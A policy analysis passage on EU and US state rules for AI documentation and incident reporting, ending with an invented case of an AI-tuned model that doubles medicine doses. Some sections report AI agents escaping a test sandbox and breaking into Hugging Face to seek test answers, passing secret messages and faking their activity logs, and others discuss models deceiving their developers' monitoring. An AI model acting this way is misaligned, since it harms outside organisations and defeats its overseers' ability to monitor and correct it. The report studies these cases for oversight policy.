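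Under Article 11, the designer must prepare technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies enough information to judge whether the system complies with the Act. The sale triggers the duty, regardless of what the designer knows or suspects. According to Recital 71, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), authorities need these records to trace how a system was developed and to monitor it in use.

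Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Much of it describes the system's parts and development, such as the architecture, the computing resources, and how the designer obtained and labeled the data. The designer must also include test results, with logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe known limits by stating the expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people, and the "foreseeable unintended outcomes".

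Point 2(b) requires the designer to describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimizes for, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. This goes well beyond the 2020 US aviation law, which comes close to requiring design reasons, but only for software that corrects an airliner's handling. Point 2(b) also covers the kind of record that owners of US nuclear plants had to reconstruct decades later.

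However, the designer decides which choices are "key". The pool-cover engineers might not have listed their sensor exception, which was one line in a small program.

### When an algorithm made the choice

Software already makes some of these choices for hiring tools. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) is about automated machine learning (AutoML) in human resources. AutoML programs can choose a model's architecture, its training settings, and which facts about each applicant the model uses.

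Suppose an AutoML program tries 400 designs for a tool that predicts which applicants will do well. It tests each on 2,000 past applications and keeps the most accurate:

chosen design = the *d* in *D* with the highest score(*d*)

People chose the set of designs *D*, the test data and the scoring method, and can explain each choice. But if someone asks why the tool considers the length of an applicant's last job, the only answer may be that designs that did so scored higher.

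A truthful entry under point 2(b) would describe what the program could choose from and how it scored the designs. It would also admit that nobody knows why the winner did better, if that is the case. It should include the runners-up, because the winner may have been lucky. If each design is really 80% accurate, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

If errors were independent, the best of 400 equally good designs would then beat their average by about 2.7 points through luck alone. Real designs tend to fail on the same applications, so the effect is smaller, but "it scored highest" can still be a weak reason for choosing a design.

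Such an entry would probably satisfy the wording of Annex IV, since choosing by score is a kind of rationale. The annex has no rule for a missing reason, whereas a US drug company must state on the label when a drug's mechanism is unknown. Without a similar rule, a designer may be tempted to invent a plausible explanation afterward.

*Designing for Ethical AI* recommends checking that AutoML software lets people oversee its choices. A reviewer could then reject a design that relied on applicants' postcodes, for example. The file would record a person's reason for accepting or rejecting each design, even if nobody had a reason for its details.

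If an AI agent makes the choices, it can also keep notes on them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes software that records research in the background as it happens and tracks which ideas came from people and which from machines. Notes made at the time should leave out less than an account written later. But the reason an agent gives in its notes may not be what led to its choice, so an authority would still want the test results.

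### What operators receive

Article 13 requires instructions for the operator that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must include the system's tested accuracy, how people should oversee it, and any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which its intended use, or misuse that the designer could reasonably foresee, could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They don't have to explain the reasons for the design.

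The word "foreseeable" makes Article 13 stricter than a duty that applies only to what a provider already knows. Article 13 is also broader than the US requirement for airliner manuals, which covers only automatic flight-control systems.

These duties do not yet apply to designers of high-risk systems. Most were originally due to comply by August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. Once the rules apply, a designer that breaches Article 11 can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools'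 *Art. 11 Technical Documentation*.

### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under Article 53, the developer must document the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results. It must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give a shorter set of information to *downstream companies*, which build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content.

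Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

Annex XI sets out what authorities can ask for, and repeats Annex IV's wording about rationale for every model that isn't exempt. It lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, although Article 53 mentions them for all models. If a developer doesn't know how much energy its model consumed, the annex allows an estimate based on the computing resources used, but it has no equivalent for a design choice that nobody can explain.

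Annex XII lists the minimum information that downstream companies receive about a model, including its architecture, inputs, outputs and training data. It omits design reasons, test results and known limits, but Article 53 requires that the information give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A company that builds a hiring tool can therefore explain in its Annex IV file why it picked a particular language model, but it may be unable to explain why the model's developer built it as it did.

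### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details unspecified, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice for developers, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't sign must demonstrate it in another way.

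The code's Model Documentation Form has a field called "Decision rationale" for how and why the developer made key choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. Another field, of about 100 words, covers the model's design and the rationale for it. Only authorities can see these two fields, and only if the AI Office requests them. The form has no field for test results or known limits. Under the code's Transparency chapter, downstream companies can ask for more information about a model's limitations, and signatories should normally provide it within 14 days.

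In 200 words, a developer can explain a few major decisions, but not the thousands of smaller choices behind a modern model.

Developers of models with systemic risk have more to write. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office a *model report* by the time it releases the model. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer first sends an interim report. The full report must include:

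- evaluation results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold;
- how the developer intends the model to behave;
- the limits of its safety measures;
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI to do so.

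In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argues that the description of a model's intended behavior must cover everything that significantly affects systemic risks, such as limits on the model's autonomy. Reviewers can compare this description with the test results, much as flight software testers compare a program with its requirements. A mismatch may reveal a hidden feature if a test happens to trigger it.

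A model report mainly gives reasons for releasing the model. A developer can use test results to argue that the risks are acceptable without knowing why the model behaves as it does, just as a drug company can use trial results. The code therefore relies mainly on behavioral evidence for the most capable models, with a short design rationale kept available if needed.

| Document | Who receives it | Design reasons | Test results | Known limits |
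|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV documentation | National authorities, notified bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 13 instructions | Operators | No | Accuracy and similar measures | Yes |
| Annex XI, all models | Authorities, on request | Yes | Not itemized, but required by Article 53 | No |
| Annex XI, systemic risk | Authorities, on request | Yes | Yes | Method for finding them |
| Annex XII information | Downstream companies | No | No | Not itemized, but required by Article 53 |
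| Model Documentation Form | Authorities and downstream companies, depending on the field | Authorities only | No | No |
| Model report | AI Office | Mainly reasons for release | Yes | Yes |

A signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. A near miss can trigger this duty, even if it involved a similar model at another company. The signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless one of a few exceptions applies.

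The code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. From the day it learns of its model's involvement, the developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must investigate the cause and state in its report if any required information is not yet available. The rule on missing information resembles the one for drug labels, but it applies only to incidents.

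### The AI Office's first requests

Nobody could enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

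The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not joined earlier voluntary talks or published summaries of their training content. Misleading answers can lead to fines.

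The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. It had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post.

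Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, which may not include a model that a company is still testing internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* does include some internal uses, such as processes essential for providing a service to others. If the Act leaves out models in testing, a developer could have to send the AI Office a long report about a released model without having to report a more dangerous one it is still testing.

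### How complete the documentation is

The most thorough recent study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers what developers make public. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models. Most companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves. Companies could then respond and clarify their practices.

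The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but Wan and colleagues have since changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

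Companies disclosed many evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones, so a test report without this information is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated the documentation of 39 models from 13 developers on 21 questions based on the Act. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42 points, with an average of 26.9 (64%). The highest score went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose makers had designed it with the Act in mind.

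*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total. It ranked xAI among the best, at about 80%, whereas Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last. Much of the difference is probably due to the scoring criteria. The *Atlas* gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues also counted many facts about data, computing and use. The *Atlas* found the largest gap in documentation of deceptive behavior. It also found information about usage under 97 different headings, which makes even complete documents hard to compare.

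Two more studies suggest that unwillingness to publish is only part of the problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept them. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *TechOps* (2025), which offers documentation templates, did not know about the Act's documentation requirements.

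Scores like these measure whether information is present more than whether it is true. Studies of public documents also can't show how well developers explain their design choices to the authorities, because those explanations are confidential.

### Burden and trade secrets

Companies objected before most of the rules applied. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. Meta declined to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that nobody can explain a whole model in a short, readable document. It also warns that a single bad decision by an AI system could break several laws and lead to several fines.

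The basic form is short, with recommended lengths that add up to about 3,000 words, and takes far less work than reconstructing a nuclear plant's design documents. Model reports take far more work than the form, but only the few developers of the most advanced models have to write them, and those developers need much of the same analysis to decide whether a release is safe. Smaller companies can shorten their model reports, and Article 11 lets them use a simplified form for high-risk systems. The postponement to 2027 and 2028 gave companies much of the extra time they wanted for high-risk systems, but it also left operators without the Article 13 instructions until then.

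The Act protects trade secrets by requiring authorities to keep what they receive confidential. Under the code, requests for items on the form must state their legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office gets model reports unredacted except where national security laws require redactions, but developers can remove sensitive commercial information from any summary they publish. Information could still leak despite these protections, which also prevent outside researchers from checking a developer's reasons. That checking falls to the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

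## US laws and proposals on disclosure by frontier AI developers

In the United States, as in the EU, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without anyone's approval. The states have moved ahead of Congress in setting disclosure rules for these companies. California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws based closely on it. All three focus on catastrophic risks and, unlike the EU's AI Act, do not require developers to document their design rationale.

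### Who must comply in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the line. Later reinforcement learning counts too, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training is finished.

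A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

A company can estimate how much computing a model will need before training it, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But computing is only a rough guide to danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that capable models may fall below the threshold. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, an equally capable one would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in 2027, which is below the threshold, and a company could build it without having to report. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that,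 California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

### Promises that become binding

A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

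The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The company chooses the tests and the danger levels, and the state enforces whatever the company has promised, which gives the company a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues had already found that many commitments in such policies were too vague to check. A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google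 DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as a model approached certain danger levels.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a *transparency report*. A smaller frontier developer can publish a page of basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

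These summaries provide behavioral evidence about only a few extreme dangers. A hospital may not learn from a transparency report how often a model invents drug doses, because the law does not require developers to report ordinary failures. Operators also get no separate instructions, only what the developer publishes for everyone.

### Models used only inside the company

A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties for use. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly to test the model does not count as deployment. Neither does using the model internally, so a developer could use its most capable model for a year without publishing a report on it.

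The law partly fills this gap by requiring confidential reports to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, companies submit these summaries through the same online portal as incident reports. The summaries and incident reports are both exempt from the state's public records law.

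The provision refers to "any" assessment but does not itself require one. That duty arises indirectly, because the company must explain in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people and programs overseeing it, and must then do what the framework describes. If a company committed to only one assessment a year in its framework, three of its four quarterly summaries might contain little.

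### Incident reports, fines and employees

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
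- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, but not the cause. US nuclear plants have had to report causes and similar earlier events since 1984, and drug companies must promptly investigate serious, unexpected reactions. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes the state AI laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. An investigator would need the activity logs and the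 exact weights and instructions the model was using at the time of the incident, all of which a developer may replace within months.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. It can also be fined for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. A $1 million fine equals 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on fines does not mention them.

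SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the concerns and responses with its directors every quarter. At Babcock & Wilcox, Kelly and Dunn would at least have learned from a monthly update that their new guidance had not gone out. But the channel is only for employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who notices a system behaving oddly while doing other work has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

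### What the summer 2026 break-ins triggered

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

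The table applies the law's four categories to the break-in.

| Reportable incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights, causing death or injury | No, since nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, since the known damage was far below the catastrophic level |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control |
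| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | Arguable |

The law's deception category does not require an injury, and it excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED, however, described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages, and Mission Local reports that they also faked parts of their activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after the official had spoken.

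Even with those facts, someone would have to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not define. The developer makes that judgment first, when it decides whether to file. The rule on nuclear defects had a similar weakness before Three Mile Island, when Dunn and Michelson each decided that their concern did not belong in the formal channel.

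Claude models also hacked into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed its cases in September and found no attempt at concealment, so the deception category would not apply. If no catastrophe or injury results, the law therefore treats a model that deceives its developer more seriously than one that openly breaks into a third party's computers.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit makes sense for stolen laptops, but less so for a model that escapes its test environment and attacks another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. California still has other legal options, and in November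 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The first year of SB 53

The fullest study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence while lawmakers are still unsure what to require. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

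The study notes that models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases that year, and it expects more such incidents with greater consequences. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the best-known case public without a report under SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they want more capacity to evaluate models independently.

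The study is mainly a guide to implementing the law, and basic choices remain open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Verification of compliance with California's SB 53 has lagged. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

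Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's terms. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report gives much more information about what the agents did than about what OpenAI knew, which would determine whether a knowledge-triggered duty applied.

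From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and may omit incidents outside the four categories. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

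### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace its entire text with California's or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor agreed to adopt much of the California text and keep several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

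California and New York now have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, and requires those developers to file ownership statements. The office can write rules, including new reporting duties. This could be the most important difference, because New York could extend reporting to a case like the Hugging Face break-in without a new law.

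Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
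| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois's start dates are slightly unclear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones the framework and audits to 2028. The provisions on transparency reports and incidents specify no delay, so they appear to apply from 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists them with the 2028 duties.

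The states' deadlines for incident reports differ in both length and starting point. Suppose an engineer finds suspicious logs on day 0, investigators have good grounds by day 3 to believe that a model deceived its monitors, and a committee formally agrees on day 20. In Illinois the report is due on day 6 at the latest. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's 72 hours run from the company's "determination", so a slow internal process like this one may push the deadline to day 23. California's deadline is day 18 if "discovering" means having good evidence, and day 35 if it means the committee's decision. Illinois's wording is the closest of the three to the nuclear rule on information "reasonably indicating" a defect, and its deadline is the hardest to postpone.

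All three states nevertheless define a catastrophe in nearly the same way. Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, so it too would not require a developer to report a break-in that injures nobody and involves no deception of the developer. Its deadline for reporting the incidents that qualify is shorter than California's.

### What an auditor would check

The Illinois audits address the complaint that nobody verifies compliance. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and other necessary material, but the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises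 and can restrict note-taking.

The audit report must describe any significant departure from the law, give "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state.

An audit of this kind would find a company that promised a test and never ran it. It would be less useful against a company that promised very little, since a vague framework is easy to follow. *The FRONTIER Act*, a proposal in the US House of Representatives, would go further by having licensed outside bodies assess whether a very large developer's framework and safety practices are *adequate* to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That is closer to what the FAA does when it reviews a safety assessment. It is also much harder, because there is no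 agreed measure of adequacy for AI models comparable to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### The federal position

No federal law generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behavior that it finds in testing. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, surveyed the existing rules for Reuters in September and found several that might apply after some other harm:

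- a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it determines that the incident is material to investors;
- every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data;
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products;
- prosecutors could try to hold a company responsible for a crime its system committed, if the company acted recklessly or knowingly.

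An unreleased model's failed attempt to escape a test environment may trigger none of these disclosure duties, because no investor has lost money, no personal data has leaked, and the company has made no false claim to a customer. Yet such a near miss could give other developers an early warning, as the 1977 event at Davis-Besse could have for the operators at Three Mile Island.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the House on June 25, 2026, would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Commerce Department would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. The bill's sponsor, Representative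 Nathaniel Moran of Texas, wants to give the government the information it needs to act quickly without unduly burdening the industry.

Requiring companies to report dangerous *capabilities* would go well beyond SB 53, since a company could have to report before anything had gone wrong. But the law's effect would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which would choose the models covered and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. The duty would also begin only once a company discovered a dangerous capability, so it would work best alongside a duty to investigate.

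On September 24, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, followed with a transparency bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). It would impose disclosure requirements on certain AI companies and have the FTC enforce them. The FTC has more experience policing what companies tell the public than judging technical reports about unreleased models. Another Senate proposal would go beyond disclosure by creating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions.

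Incident reporting was still a proposal when Merken and Scarcella wrote in mid-September, and the senators had not yet presented their bill. In November, the Carnegie study still described the federal government as grappling with these questions.

Any federal law would also affect the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and developers can meet its incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard that California has designated. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI for fear of slowing development, while states have increasingly agreed on requiring published safety frameworks. Companies reasonably complain about having to meet several sets of deadlines.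 Americans for Responsible Innovation worries instead that Congress will adopt California's rules as the national standard without adding any way to verify compliance.

### Reporting how much research AI does

The state laws do not directly require developers to disclose how much of their research is done by AI. The summaries of internal use come closest, but they cover catastrophic risk, and a company may not consider faster research a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further and calls on developers to disclose plans to use AI in developing a model.

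The Carnegie study identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, as a challenge California still has to address. Two policy groups proposed that developers report on AI-run research: the Institute for Progress in August 2026 and Americans for Responsible Innovation in October.

A law of this kind would have to specify what to measure. Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of research work that Claude "leads", which is different from how much faster the research goes. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

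1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If AI does a quarter of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 1.3 times as fast. If it does nine-tenths of the work, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. The remaining human work limits the overall speed until very little of it is left, so AI's share of the work can rise steadily while most of the speedup comes late and suddenly. A regulator would want every company to report both the share and the speedup, calculated in the same way.

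Developers would also have to file the report often. With an annual report filed in March 2026, a regulator would have had only Anthropic's figure of 1% for a year, while quarterly reports would have shown much of the rise by August.

One objection is that the numbers are easy to manipulate. A company can divide its work into tasks in whatever way gives the more convenient share, and at Anthropic, Claude models rated how automated each task was. Another objection is that nobody knows what level should cause alarm, so a regulator might collect figures for years without being able to act on them. Companies would also reveal commercially valuable information about how they work. These are better reasons for careful definitions and confidential filing than for having no reports, since both Anthropic and OpenAI already collect such figures for themselves.

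### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 5, 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what an outside check can add. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

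METR estimates how fast models improve, which matters more for safety than the share of tasks AI leads. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer problems may be slower. Readers also cannot verify much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

Anthropic's concern about helping other developers move faster is plausible. If AI-run research is dangerous because it moves too fast, publicly describing the best methods could increase the danger. But Anthropic decided whether to invite METR and what the public could read, and another developer is free to invite nobody. A legal duty could require every large developer to submit to such an assessment and give a government agency the full evidence in confidence. Anthropic's concern would be a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from the agency than from competitors, provided the agency could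 keep it secure.

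## Applying the duties to a system designed by AI

A developer that leaves design work to AI agents can report everything it knows and still omit the most dangerous fact about its model. To show how much the existing duties would help, this section applies them to a single invented case, in which all the numbers are also invented.

### An invented model that adds up doses

A large AI developer wants its next model to be better at office work. In March it gives a group of AI agents a budget and nine days to raise the model's scores on a set of office tasks. The agents run 4,000 small training experiments and keep 212 changes to the training recipe. Change 148, which adds a grader that deducts points when a list repeats an item, raises the average score by 0.4 points. An engineer approves the recipe after reading a two-page summary that does not mention change 148.

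The resulting model writes tidier lists. If an invoice has two lines for printer paper, the model merges them and adds up the quantities, as most people would want. But it sometimes does the same with medicines. Suppose a pharmacy switches a user between warfarin, a blood thinner, and Coumadin, a brand name for the same drug, and her receipt lists both at 5 mg a day. When she photographs the receipt and asks for a list of her medicines, the model writes "warfarin, 10 mg a day," which is twice her actual dose.

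The model makes this mistake only when a drug appears under two names next to a column of prices, which happens about once in every 100,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, it produces about 100 wrong lists daily. No person or AI agent chose this behavior or knows about it.

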